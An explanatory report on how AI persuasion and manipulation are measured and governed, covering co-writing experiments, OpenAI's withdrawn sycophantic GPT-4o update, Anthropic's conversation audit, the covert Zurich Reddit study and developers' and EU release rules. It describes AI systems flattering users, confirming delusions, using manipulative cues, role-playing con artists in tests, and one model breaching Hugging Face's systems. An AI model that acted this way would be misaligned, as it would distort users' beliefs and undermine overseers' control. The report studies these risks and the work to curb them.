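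In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant whose suggested phrases favoured one side. They wrote more in favour of that side and also leaned towards it in a later survey. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025), Fisher, Feng and colleagues had 299 Americans form opinions on unfamiliar policies and divide a public budget with the help of a liberal, conservative or neutral model. Participants moved towards the model's politics, even when they supported the other party. The researchers had told the model what politics to express but had not asked it to persuade anyone.

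These slants were deliberate and fairly strong, so the experiments show that an assistant can influence people without trying to persuade them, but not how much an ordinary product does. Suppose a popular assistant's accidental slant moves users by 0.5 points a month, and half the population asks it about the subject. With 40 per cent persistence, the accumulation formula gives an average shift of about 0.4 points across the population, four times the lasting effect of the campaign chatbot. Akbulut and colleagues similarly argue that small harms to individuals from manipulation may add up to a large harm to society. Yet an experiment would need about 14,000 people per group to detect the half-point monthly effect reliably, given the adjusted standard deviation of 15 points used earlier.

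If several assistants slant in different directions, their effects may cancel out in the national average while their users' views move further apart. Sycophancy can also divide people. Ibrahim and colleagues cite research in which one conversation with a sycophantic AI made people's political views more extreme. Suppose half the users start at 30 out of 100 and move to 25, and the other half start at 70 and move to 75. The average stays at 50, so an evaluator looking only at the average would report no persuasive effect, although everyone had moved by 5 points.

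### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company explained the failure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI's standard tests had given good results, and the small number of users who tried the new version in a randomised comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy, and the company decided to release the update.

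OpenAI thought several changes had combined to cause the problem. One was an additional training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened other signals that limited flattery. The company also said the product's memory could sometimes make sycophancy worse.

Ordinary persuasion tests measure movement towards a fixed position, so they would probably have missed the updated GPT-4o's tendency to support whatever position the user already held. A better test would present the same dilemma from opposite sides, for example once from each partner in a quarrel, and check whether the model tells both sides they are right.

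OpenAI's comparison with real users measured whether people liked the model, so it didn't prevent the release. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people hold short conversations with an affirming, a neutral and a challenging AI, and 54.6 per cent preferred the affirming one. Kirk and colleagues also found that ratings from early sessions overestimate how much people will like a relationship-seeking model later. A developer who relies on immediate approval can therefore train or release a model that serves its users worse over time.

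### Signs of influence in real conversations

Developers can look for harm in conversations people have already had. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) did this at Anthropic in *Who's in Charge?*, checking 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for *disempowerment potential*, meaning signs that a conversation could distort a person's beliefs, replace their own value judgements or lead them to act against their values.

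An AI classifier removed irrelevant conversations, and a stronger model rated the rest. To protect privacy, the researchers studied summaries of groups of similar conversations instead of reading individual users' messages. In severe cases, the model might confirm a user's belief that relatives and intelligence services were working together to persecute them, or write all of a user's romantic messages, which the user apparently sent.

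About 0.076 per cent of conversations, or one in 1,300, had severe potential to distort beliefs. The researchers calculate that a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of these. Sycophantic agreement was the most common mechanism, well ahead of invented information. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in below 1 per cent of those about software development.

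They also looked for signs of actual harm, such as users acting on a false belief or regretting a message the AI had written. They found evidence of distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018 per cent. They think the true rates are probably at least this high, because someone who regrets following an AI's advice may never return to say so.

Classification errors could also inflate the figures. The stronger model's ratings were within one severity level of human ratings more than 95 per cent of the time, but that still allows for mistakes about very rare cases. If it wrongly labelled one in 2,000 harmless conversations as severe, those errors alone would produce a rate of 0.05 per cent, about two-thirds of the measured 0.076 per cent. The initial screening would prevent some of these errors.

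The study has no control group, so it cannot show what the same people would have believed or done without Claude. Claude may have strengthened a user's existing belief in a conspiracy, or the user might have found the same encouragement elsewhere. Sharma and colleagues could also examine only single conversations, although influence may build up over many. Still, their results show which kinds of conversation a randomised study should examine. In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential received more thumbs-up ratings than average, which fits OpenAI's explanation of what went wrong with GPT-4o.

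### The Reddit experiment

Researchers at the University of Zurich studied AI persuasion on the Reddit forum r/changemyview without telling its users. Users there post an opinion, invite others to argue against it and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their view. Over several months from late 2024, the researchers posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments from accounts that appeared to belong to people. Some comments used false identities, including those of a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor. For some replies, the researchers first used another model to infer the original poster's age, gender and politics from that user's earlier posts.

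The design avoided several weaknesses of paid experiments. Nobody was paid to read the comments, people were discussing subjects they had chosen, and the AI had to compete with other users' replies. But the users had not agreed to take part, and the forum's rules prohibited undisclosed AI comments. Someone who posted about a painful experience could have confided in an AI posing as a survivor. The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, after the researchers told them about it. After users and Reddit protested, the researchers decided not to publish.

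According to a draft that circulated at the time, the AI comments earned deltas at three to six times the rate of human ones. Outsiders cannot check this against the data, and the comparison would be hard to interpret even if the count were correct, because nobody randomly assigned posts to human or AI commenters. People chose when to comment and sometimes posted a joke or a question, whereas the researchers' accounts posted prepared arguments. The accounts' false identities may also have made their comments more persuasive, so the result does not isolate the quality of the AI's reasoning.

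A delta shows that someone publicly acknowledged a change of view, but not how large the change was, whether it lasted a month or whether it affected a vote. The people who posted had also asked to have their minds changed, so they are a poor guide to voters who haven't. Despite its realistic setting, the experiment therefore gives no usable estimate for the 8 points in the population calculation.

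### Measuring effects after release

Researchers could measure the effect on people who choose to talk to a chatbot without deceiving them about whether it is an AI. The net zero campaign could ask everyone who opens its chatbot to join a study, then randomly give half of those who agree the persuasive conversation and the other half an unrelated one. Both groups would contain only people who had chosen to talk. To detect an effect of 8 points, the researchers would need about 55 people per group if they could adjust for initial opinions, or about 150 if not. Asking for consent would still put some people off, so take-up in the study would differ from that of the ordinary chatbot.

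*Consenting user panels* would consist of people who already use a product. Members would share their conversations and answer surveys every month, and some could agree to randomly assigned changes, such as having the assistant's memory switched off. This would test long-term use much better than a few weeks of conversations on set topics.

People who are willing to share months of private conversations are probably unusual, and they may write more cautiously once they know that researchers can read them. The conversations also contain information about partners, patients and colleagues who never gave consent. If researchers say in advance exactly which kind of influence they are studying, they could reduce the effect, as the experiment with disclosure cards suggests. They could instead describe the purpose in general terms at first and explain it fully afterwards. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues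 gave their participants a full explanation at the end and let them have their data permanently deleted, which protects participants but cannot undo a change of belief.

With *randomised product changes*, a developer could, for example, give some ordinary users the existing assistant and others a less sycophantic version, then survey both groups. The survey would include people who hardly use the product, so it would measure the effect on everyone offered it. But with the same standard deviation of 15 points, detecting the campaign chatbot's immediate average effect of 0.24 points would take about 61,000 people per group, and detecting the 0.096 points that remain after a month would take about 383,000 per group. Few researchers outside the companies could recruit so many people.

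Companies already test new versions of their products on users who have accepted only general terms of service, which is a weak basis for an experiment on political beliefs. In a well-known study published in 2014, researchers changed the emotional content of nearly 690,000 Facebook users' feeds without asking them to consent to the experiment. A more defensible design would ask for consent and test removing a suspected slant, so that no one receives a more manipulative product than before. Even then, a study during an election could affect some people's votes, so the researchers would need a rule for stopping it early.

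*Access for outside researchers* would make it harder for a company to choose only favourable questions or results. Meta allowed academics to study Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. In one experiment, with more than 20,000 consenting users on each platform, some users got a chronological feed instead of the usual ranking of posts. This changed what they saw but had no significant effect on their political attitudes over three months. But the project's independent observer called the arrangement "independence by permission", because Meta employees handled the raw data and researchers depended on the company's cooperation.

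Access to chatbot conversations raises greater privacy problems than access to social media posts, because people tell assistants things they would not post. Outside researchers could work on the company's secure systems and take away only statistics or summaries, much as Sharma and colleagues did internally, but summaries make it hard to check individual classifications. Linking one user's conversations over several months would let researchers study how effects accumulate, but would create a detailed record that could identify the person even without a name.

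Researchers also need to find out what chatbot use replaces. Tappin suggests using methods from social media research, including time-use diaries, short surveys during the day and experiments in which people stop using a product for a while. Diaries depend on people reporting accurately, and records of online activity miss the conversation someone would have had with a friend. Taking an assistant away could distress people who rely on it for support, so participants should be able to resume using it at any time. The most attached users are also the most likely to resume, which would bias the comparison.

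## How developers and European rules use persuasion tests before release

Studies of long-term users take months and need a finished product, so a developer deciding whether to release a model has to rely on shorter tests. OpenAI included persuasion in its release criteria from December 2023 to April 2025. Google added harmful manipulation to its criteria in September 2025, and the European Union's code of practice for the most capable models lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers must assess. Neither company's framework nor the European code gives a number of points at which a model would be too persuasive to release.

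### OpenAI's four levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) covered four kinds of catastrophic risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and models acting autonomously. Shortly before, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that he expected AI to be capable of "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence", as The Decoder reported.

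OpenAI defined each level of persuasion by the kind of human persuasion a model could match. Strong persuasion, such as a personal conversation or a polished podcast, usually takes people a lot of work, but a model could produce it at almost no cost.

| Level | The model is as persuasive as | OpenAI's concern | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | A low-quality article | Negligible, since such articles are already common | Release allowed |
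| Medium | A typical newspaper opinion piece, or a conversation with a randomly chosen person | Cheap help for biased journalism, campaigns and ordinary scams | Release allowed |
| High | A "country-wide change agent" | Dramatic effects on elections | No release until safeguards bring the risk down to medium |
| Critical | Someone who could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest | Control of nation-states, extraction of secrets | No further development until safeguards bring the risk down to high |

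OpenAI rated each model with and without its safeguards. A high rating without safeguards required stronger protection against theft of the model's weights, and the rating with safeguards determined whether the company could release the model. Limiting access to trusted users could count as a safeguard, so even a highly persuasive model might have reached some customers. OpenAI (2025) restated the rule on further development in a February update on its voluntary commitments.

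The framework includes an imaginary case in which a model is rated high risk for persuasion. OpenAI's testing team reports the rating to an internal safety group, which accepts the evidence. The company then suspends the release and protects the model's weights from thieves such as foreign disinformation groups. Its leaders approve a set of safeguards, a decision the board could overrule. The team tests the model again with the safeguards in place and finds a medium risk. An outside auditor confirms the result, if a qualified one is available, and the release goes ahead. The example doesn't specify which safeguards made the model less persuasive.

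The boundary between medium and high was also vague. OpenAI didn't define a country-wide change agent or explain how to compare a model with one, and it called its thresholds speculative. The models that later outperformed professional canvassers were more persuasive than a "typical randomly-assigned individual", but that result doesn't show whether they reached the high level.

OpenAI sketched some tests, with placeholders instead of results. Some would have measured people's opinions after they read political articles or had long-term conversations with a digital "friend". Others would have measured actions, such as donating to charity, installing a browser extension or entering a password on a fraudulent website. One would have tested whether a model could convince OpenAI employees to copy its weights to a new location.

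### The tests OpenAI ran

OpenAI measured people's opinions when it tested GPT-4o. Its August 2024 system card, the safety report that accompanies a release, compares articles and chatbot conversations from the model with articles by professional writers. The model was not more persuasive overall, but it did better in three of twelve comparisons, so OpenAI rated its text as just inside the medium level for persuasion.

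OpenAI tested the model's voice separately, on more than 3,800 people in US states without a close Senate race. Audio clips from GPT-4o had 78 per cent of the effect of human recordings, and its spoken conversations had 65 per cent of the effect of conversations with a person. Both effects had almost disappeared a week later. The company rated the voice's persuasion risk as low.

OpenAI used quicker tests for its later system cards. One used posts from r/changemyview, the Reddit forum where the University of Zurich researchers ran their experiment, but OpenAI didn't post anything there. It had models reply to existing posts, then asked human raters to score the models' replies and people's replies for persuasiveness from 1 to 5. A model's percentile was the probability that a random reply from the model scored higher than a random human reply. GPT-4o and the reasoning models o1 and o3-mini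 were between the 80th and 90th percentiles. OpenAI considered anything above the 95th clearly superhuman.

A percentile measures how often the model's replies score higher than human replies, but not by how much. A model whose replies all scored slightly higher than every human reply would be at the 100th percentile, even if its replies hardly changed anyone's opinion. The raters were also judging arguments about somebody else's view, and the experiments on personalised advertisements showed that ratings of persuasiveness predict changes of opinion poorly.

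Two other tests replaced the human audience with a model:

- In *MakeMePay*, one model plays a con artist and another plays someone who has just received $100. The con artist tries to get a donation. OpenAI recorded how often it succeeded and how much money it obtained.
- In *MakeMeSay*, one model has a secret codeword, for example "car", and tries to get another model to say it without using the word first. The other model does not know about the game.

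The two scores in MakeMePay can rank models differently. GPT-4.5 obtained payments more often than OpenAI's earlier models, partly by asking for only $2 or $3, so the payments it received tended to be smaller. If one model gets $3 in 60 per cent of conversations and another gets $50 in 10 per cent, the first succeeds more often, but the second makes more money, averaging $5 per conversation compared with $1.80.

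These tests are fast and cheap, but they measure how well one model can manipulate another. Simulated users can respond to persuasion differently from people, so neither a high nor a low score establishes whether a model could defraud a person.

In its system cards, OpenAI gave a medium rating for persuasion to GPT-4o, o1, o3-mini, GPT-4.5 and the model behind deep research, its tool for writing long reports from online sources. Medium was the highest rating at which OpenAI could release a model, so none of these ratings blocked a release.

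### The deep research decision

In February 2025, concern about persuasion appeared to have restricted a release. In its system card for deep research, OpenAI said it would offer the model in ChatGPT but not through its API, which lets other companies build products on its models, while it reconsidered its approach to persuasion. It thought the model was too slow and expensive for mass disinformation, but wanted to study risks such as personalised persuasion before offering it through the API.

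The framework didn't require this restriction, because OpenAI had rated the model medium. The company then withdrew its explanation and revised the system card. According to TechCrunch, which had reported the decision, OpenAI said that the card was wrongly worded and that its work on persuasion was separate from its plans for the API.

The case is therefore weak evidence that a persuasion test has ever held back a model. OpenAI made GPT-4.5 available through the API within days of publishing the deep research system card, even though GPT-4.5 had the same persuasion rating and did better than earlier OpenAI models at both MakeMePay and MakeMeSay. OpenAI added deep research models to the API in June 2025, after it had removed persuasion from its framework.

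### Why OpenAI removed persuasion

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), published on 15 April, tracks only biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. To qualify for tracking, a risk must meet five criteria:

- There must be a plausible way for the harm to happen.
- OpenAI must be able to measure the capability behind it.
- The harm must be severe, which means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
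- The harm must be new, in the sense that nobody could have caused it in the same way, at the same scale or for the same cost with the tools available in 2021.
- The harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy.

OpenAI says that persuasion does not fit the criteria and cites its definition of severe harm, but it does not discuss each criterion. Under that definition, an election decided by manipulated voters would count as severe harm only if it led to mass casualties or enormous economic losses. The 2023 framework defined catastrophic risk similarly, as hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or severe harm to many people, but still included dramatic effects on elections. OpenAI's treatment of persuasion has therefore changed more than its definition of harm.

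OpenAI's other reason is that many of the problems need solutions across society. It mentions its work with C2PA, a coalition that develops technical standards for showing where digital content came from, and its support for state laws on the subject in Florida and California. It also says it will keep studying how persuasive its models are and how they affect users emotionally. None of this commits it to delaying a release because of a persuasion result.

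The framework still covers some related abilities. The 2023 version included tests of deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving access or information) under persuasion. The 2025 version mentions social engineering under *long-range autonomy*, a model's ability to carry out a long plan without human direction, and deception under a model's ability to undermine its safeguards. Both are research categories, which OpenAI studies without setting a release threshold. However, if a model reaches a high level in one of the tracked risks, OpenAI has to show that its safeguards also hold against these abilities.

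The revision also removed the low and medium ratings, which OpenAI said had played no operational role. Fortune (2025) reported that some safety experts welcomed the new framework's clearer categories and its attention to models that evade safeguards, while others, including the former OpenAI employee Steven Adler, expressed concern.

### Did later revisions restore it?

In May 2026, OpenAI again listed harmful manipulation as a risk, this time in a separate document. The *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company complies with a California law on advanced AI and with the European code of practice. Its four systemic risks are cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, and harmful manipulation, which includes influence operations and election interference.

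OpenAI describes three tiers of capability for each of the first three risks and estimates the probability and severity of harm. It describes no tiers for manipulation and says it is still at an early stage of working out how to assess that risk. It thinks monitoring after release may be a better response to manipulation than testing models beforehand.

OpenAI also says it won't deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, which in principle covers manipulation. But it has published no tier or other criterion under which a particular test result would make the risk unacceptable, so the document doesn't restore the 2023 release gate. When OpenAI (2026) announced the document, it said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

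In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, much of which dates from 2023. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that it did so because its models were approaching or crossing the framework's thresholds and because safety standards had to become stricter as models grew more capable. The announcement came after an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, and after signs that another model, Astra, might have reached the critical level for cybersecurity.

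The changes it lists are closer monitoring, earlier safeguards during development and more research into how models reason. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, estimates that the monitoring adds about 20 per cent to computing costs. None of the changes concerns persuasion. On 1 September, OpenAI rated Astra critical for cybersecurity in *Path to Astra*. For its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI still linked there to the April 2025 announcement of the version that leaves out persuasion.

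### Google's exploratory level

In September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, Google added a critical capability level for harmful manipulation in version 3 of its Frontier Safety Framework. Version 3.1, published in April 2026, keeps it. A model reaches this level if its conversations can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" where the stakes are high, and if this could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm beyond what would happen without generative AI.

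A model would have to meet several conditions at once. The context has to be high-stakes, so a large effect on opinions about a minor tax would not qualify. The harm also has to be severe in scale, which excludes a single successful fraud. The definition covers both beliefs and behaviour, which matters because conversations that change opinions don't always change what people do.

Google calls the level exploratory because research on severe harm from manipulation is at an early stage, and it says the definition may change substantially. Version 3.1 also introduces a lower level for weapons risks, covering harm that is significant but not severe. It has no such level for manipulation, so a model that could cause only this lesser harm by manipulating people would not reach any of the framework's capability levels.

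If a model reaches the manipulation level, Google recommends "security level 2+" for its weights. This is the second level on a scale developed by the research organisation RAND, with added protections against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups, including background checks and round-the-clock incident response. Google makes the same recommendation for weapons and cyberattacks, but recommends level 4 for models that could automate AI research.

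Google gives two reasons for not recommending more expensive protection against the theft of model weights when the risk is manipulation. It expects the harm to develop more slowly than in other scenarios, and it thinks society can defend itself against large-scale misuse. For a public release, Google would also need a *safety case*, a structured argument, which others can examine, that the remaining risk is acceptable.

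### The Gemini 3 Pro decision

For example, Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025) concluded that the model had not reached any critical level, including the one for manipulation, and that the risk of releasing it was acceptable.

The main evidence on manipulation came from an experiment with 610 British participants, a smaller version of the design that Akbulut and colleagues later published. Of the participants, 421 talked to a model instructed to persuade them and given a list of manipulative tactics it could use, and 189 read flash cards. The researchers compared how much the two groups' beliefs changed and how willing they were to donate or sign a petition.

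On most measures, Gemini 3 Pro and the older Gemini 2.5 Pro both did significantly better than the cards. Google found no significant difference between the two models and reported that the results did not come near its alert thresholds.

The comparison between the models was probably too small to reveal a moderate improvement. Suppose half the people who talked to the older model changed their minds. Even if 421 people had talked to each model, the experiment would have had 80 per cent power only for a difference of

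2.8 × √(2 × 0.25/421) ≈ 0.10

or about 10 percentage points. If the 421 were divided equally between the two models, the figure would be about 14. An improvement of five points could easily have gone unnoticed, so "no significant uplift" doesn't mean that the new model was no more manipulative in its effects than the old one.

Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, both when told to persuade and when asked only to help a simulated user make a decision. This had little effect on the release decision because Google defines its critical level by what a malicious user could achieve, so it relies mainly on efficacy. Google said it would keep monitoring the behaviour and explore further safeguards.

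Outside testers also sent the model about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and threats to democracy. They found a low rate of overtly harmful replies but did not test whether such replies would change anyone's mind.

### An undisclosed threshold

The manipulation section of the Gemini report gives no value for the alert threshold and doesn't explain how Google set it. According to the framework, the threshold may depend on test results, expert judgement and other information, and Google may change it if models improve faster than expected.

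Outsiders therefore can't check the claim that Gemini 3 Pro was not near the threshold. They can see that it was more persuasive than the cards, but not whether an odds ratio of 3, 5 or 10 would have alarmed Google. The cybersecurity section is more informative. Google reports that the model solved 11 of 12 hard challenges, which put it above the alert threshold. Google concluded that the model was still below the critical level because it solved none of 13 more realistic challenges.

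A published numerical threshold for manipulation could still be poorly chosen. The critical level refers to severe harm in high-stakes contexts, whereas the experiment measured opinions, petitions and small donations after one conversation, so experts have to judge how those results relate to severe harm.

Google may not repeat the experiment for every update. It assesses a new frontier model before its first public release, and later versions if they have gained capabilities that could undermine the earlier conclusion. It therefore relies partly on quicker checks, including general performance benchmarks, to notice changes in persuasiveness. Post-training could make a model more persuasive without raising its scores much on those benchmarks.

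### Anthropic, Meta and xAI

In its October 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic acknowledged that highly persuasive models might be dangerous but said the capability was not yet understood well enough to include in its commitments. Anthropic had published persuasion experiments on its Claude models earlier that year but had not linked the results to a release threshold. Its usage policy prohibits influence operations and election interference.

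Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons but sets no threshold for persuasion. xAI's risk management framework of August 2025 deals mainly with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Under its limit for dishonesty, a model must lie less than half the time on a test that pressures it to lie. The test is relevant to deception but doesn't measure whether anyone believes the lies. xAI also used MakeMeSay to test Grok 4 in 2025, after OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its own framework.

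### The European code of practice

In Europe, developers no longer have the only say in whether to assess manipulation. The EU's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the *systemic risks* of their most capable general-purpose models, which are risks that could affect society on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission can also designate models below that level, based on factors such as how many people use them.

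The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Its safety chapter lists harmful manipulation among the systemic risks that signatories must always consider, along with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. It defines the risk as strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations, or of people who make high-stakes decisions, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. It highlights long exchanges in which people don't realise they are being influenced.

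Before a signatory places such a model on the European market, it must work out how the model could cause harm, test it with up-to-date methods, and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. It compares the result with risk tiers it defined in advance. If the risk is unacceptable, it must add safeguards, restrict the model or keep it off the market. It then explains its decision in a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Often it must also bring in independent evaluators.

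The code doesn't require a specific persuasion test or set a maximum persuasive effect. A company could use an experiment with human participants, simulated conversations or another method, as long as it can defend its choice. Two signatories could therefore test similar models in different ways, set different risk tiers and both conclude that the risk is acceptable.

The code calls for measurable tiers for all four named risks and for tests before release, but OpenAI has published no tiers for manipulation and prefers to monitor its models after release. However, OpenAI's published governance framework is only a summary of the framework that the code requires, so the company may have given the AI Office more detail.

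The code also addresses changes after release, which a rule based only on training computation would not cover. Signatories must update their report if the grounds for accepting a risk no longer hold. OpenAI says it would do so, for example, if further post-training materially changed a model's capabilities. It also decides every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating.

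Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally takes on a developer's obligations only if the modification uses more than a third as much computation as the original training. Post-training a model for persuasion takes far less, so a campaign that trained an open model to persuade voters would probably not have to carry out these assessments.

### Signatories and enforcement

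OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the provisions on manipulation. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. The act still applies to Meta, which must show in some other way that it has assessed and reduced systemic risks.

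These duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model or appoint experts to test it, and require a company to reduce a risk. If necessary, it can restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the market. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market when the duties took effect.

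### The separate ban on manipulative practices

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the AI Act has prohibited some manipulation by AI systems, whatever the size of the model. The ban covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The techniques must also lead people to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A related provision protects people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or their social or economic situation.

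The ban covers systems that have the effect of distorting behaviour as well as those with that objective, so it does not require proof of intent. It applies both to companies that use an AI system and to those that develop the model. When the assistant on the gym's website invents a midnight deadline, it uses a deceptive technique that could lead Ana to sign a contract she would otherwise have refused. A year's membership may not be significant harm, in which case the ban would not apply, although consumer law might. The case would be stronger if the assistant exploited her shame about her body to sell her a dangerous diet.

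National authorities enforce the ban, with fines of up to 7 per cent of worldwide turnover or €35 million, whichever is higher. Article 5 doesn't require a persuasion experiment before release, and a good result in one would not be a defence. Even if a developer followed the code and correctly concluded that its model posed no systemic risk of manipulation, the gym could still break the law with the instructions it wrote for its assistant.

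## Should persuasive capability hold back a release?

A developer that wants persuasion to count in its release decisions first has to write down which result would stop a release, and the wording matters a lot. Suppose it tests a new model and its predecessor on 1,000 people each. The new model comes out 1.0 point more persuasive, with a standard error of 0.67, so the 95 per cent interval runs from about −0.3 to 2.3 points.

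The interval includes zero and extends to 2.3 points, so the model would pass a rule that blocks release only if there is a significant increase, but fail a rule that allows release only if the experiment excludes an increase of 2 points.

The first rule has no effect unless someone shows that the new model is more persuasive. The second requires the developer to show that it isn't much more persuasive. The table gives the chance that a model passes each rule, using the adjusted standard deviation of 15 points from earlier.

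| Rule | People per model | Chance of passing if nothing has changed | Chance of passing if the true increase is 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No significant increase | 200 | 97.5% | 73% |
| No significant increase | 1,000 | 97.5% | 15% |
| Exclude a 2-point increase | 200 | 27% | 2.5% |
| Exclude a 2-point increase | 1,000 | 85% | 2.5% |

Under the first rule, a developer can make a more persuasive model more likely to be released by testing fewer people. Under the second, a small experiment mainly hurts the developer, who would have to hold back 73 per cent of updates that had not changed persuasiveness, and so has a reason to pay for a larger experiment.

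More data can also reverse both verdicts. If the developer tested 4,000 people per model and again found a difference of 1.0 point, the interval would run from 0.3 to 1.7, and the model would fail the first rule and pass the second. The developer should fix the number of participants in advance, because anyone who keeps recruiting until the model passes will get a pass too often.

Google's comparison of Gemini 3 Pro with its predecessor, which found no significant difference, resembles the first rule. OpenAI has applied something closer to the second for other risks, saying it has treated models as crossing a capability threshold when it could not rule out that they had. It has published no threshold for manipulation to which it could apply the same caution.

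### Five one-point rises

Suppose a company's current model has an effect of 10 points compared with an unrelated chat, and each of its next five models is 1 point more persuasive than the one before. If every comparison gives the result above, all five pass the first rule, and the effect reaches 15 points without any comparison showing a significant increase. But results would vary by chance. With 1,000 new participants per model in each comparison, at least one of the five would show a significant increase about 85 per cent of the time. With 200 per model, that falls to about 40 per cent.

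The stricter rule doesn't solve the problem. Each model really is less than 2 points above the last, so a company that tested 10,000 people per model would have a more than 98 per cent chance of passing all five times. It would have good evidence for every decision, but its models would still end up 5 points above where they started.

Comparing every successor with a fixed baseline, the original 10-point model, would show the total increase. The fifth successor is 5 points more persuasive than the original, and even with 1,000 people per model the interval would run from about 3.7 to 6.3. If the company had to rule out a 2-point increase over the original, it could release the first successor after a large enough experiment, but it almost certainly couldn't release the second.

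To use a fixed baseline, the company must keep the old model running and test it alongside the new one, because the old score came from different participants and perhaps different issues. A company that uses its current model as the baseline accepts whatever that model can already do, while comparing the new model with an unrelated chat measures the whole effect.

Existing frameworks deal with part of this problem. Google compares later versions of a model with the last version it fully assessed, so several small updates can together trigger a new assessment. According to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a fourfold increase in effective computation or six months' worth of fine-tuning triggered a comprehensive assessment under Anthropic's 2024 policy. A limit on accumulated fine-tuning helps catch slow changes, but that policy set no threshold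 for persuasion.

Other companies' releases can also raise the baseline. Google may consider rivals' models when judging the risk of its own. OpenAI allows itself to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without them. It must first find that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, then acknowledge it publicly and remain more protective than the rival. These conditions don't currently cover persuasion. Without similar conditions for persuasion, five companies could in turn each release a model one point more persuasive than the best available, raising the baseline by five points while each truthfully claimed to have added only one.

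### What a threshold would need

Even with a fixed baseline, the 2 points in the example are arbitrary. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) defines a capability threshold as the level at which access to a model would significantly enhance someone's ability to cause severe harm, compared with existing tools. A persuasion threshold must therefore link points to severe harm.

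That link depends on how many people the model reaches. Suppose the harm to prevent is a one-point shift in the average opinion of an electorate, measured a month after the campaign. With the net zero campaign's 5 per cent take-up, 60 per cent completion and 40 per cent persistence, the conversation would need an immediate effect of

1 / (0.05 × 0.60 × 0.40) ≈ 83 points

which is hardly possible on a scale of 0 to 100. If half the electorate started a conversation, the required effect would be 8.3 points, and leading models already exceed that. The same harm therefore implies a threshold ten times higher or lower, depending on an assumption about take-up that no persuasion experiment can supply.

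Average opinion is the wrong measure for fraud. OpenAI's systemic risks include a model's material contribution to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in losses, from a single incident. A fraudulent chatbot that contacted ten million people and took $10,000 from one in a hundred would cause losses of that size, if all those thefts count as one incident. An experiment on opinions about the state pension age would not show whether a model could do this. The developer would need a test closer to the crime, such as whether participants hand over an invented password, and a threshold based on successful attempts.

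A threshold also needs a margin for methods that nobody has tested. Suppose experts agree that an effect of 15 points would be dangerous. A reward model that chose among draft replies added 3.1 points to the smaller Llama model in the *Science* study, and the upper half of the confidence interval adds another 1.3 points in an experiment with 1,000 people per group. The alert threshold would then be

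15 − 3.1 − 1.3 = 10.6 points

That happens to be the average effect the researchers estimated for leading models in 2025, so a company with this gate would already have had to respond. Better testing can reduce the margin. OpenAI treats any single test as a lower bound on what a model can do, and says testers should fine-tune a model if the company plans to publish its weights. A developer that had already tried persuasion training would need a margin only for improvements on that training.

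Finally, a developer's response to a high persuasion score has to reduce the harm. When OpenAI kept its deep research model out of the API but offered it in ChatGPT, it prevented other companies from building campaign tools on the model but did not protect ChatGPT's users. Withholding a model from everyone achieves little if people who want to misuse it can get an equally persuasive one elsewhere. A developer can also take a milder step, such as blocking some uses or requiring the model to be more accurate.

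### The case for a gate

Leading models are now better than professionals at persuading people through typed messages, which is the main reason to treat the capability as new. In their expert study, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a separate effect for each human persuader in the first two experiments. None of the 318 estimates was higher than the AI's average, and the best individual, a coached debater, was 4 points below it. Among participants who had opposed a policy, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent across the groups of human persuaders.

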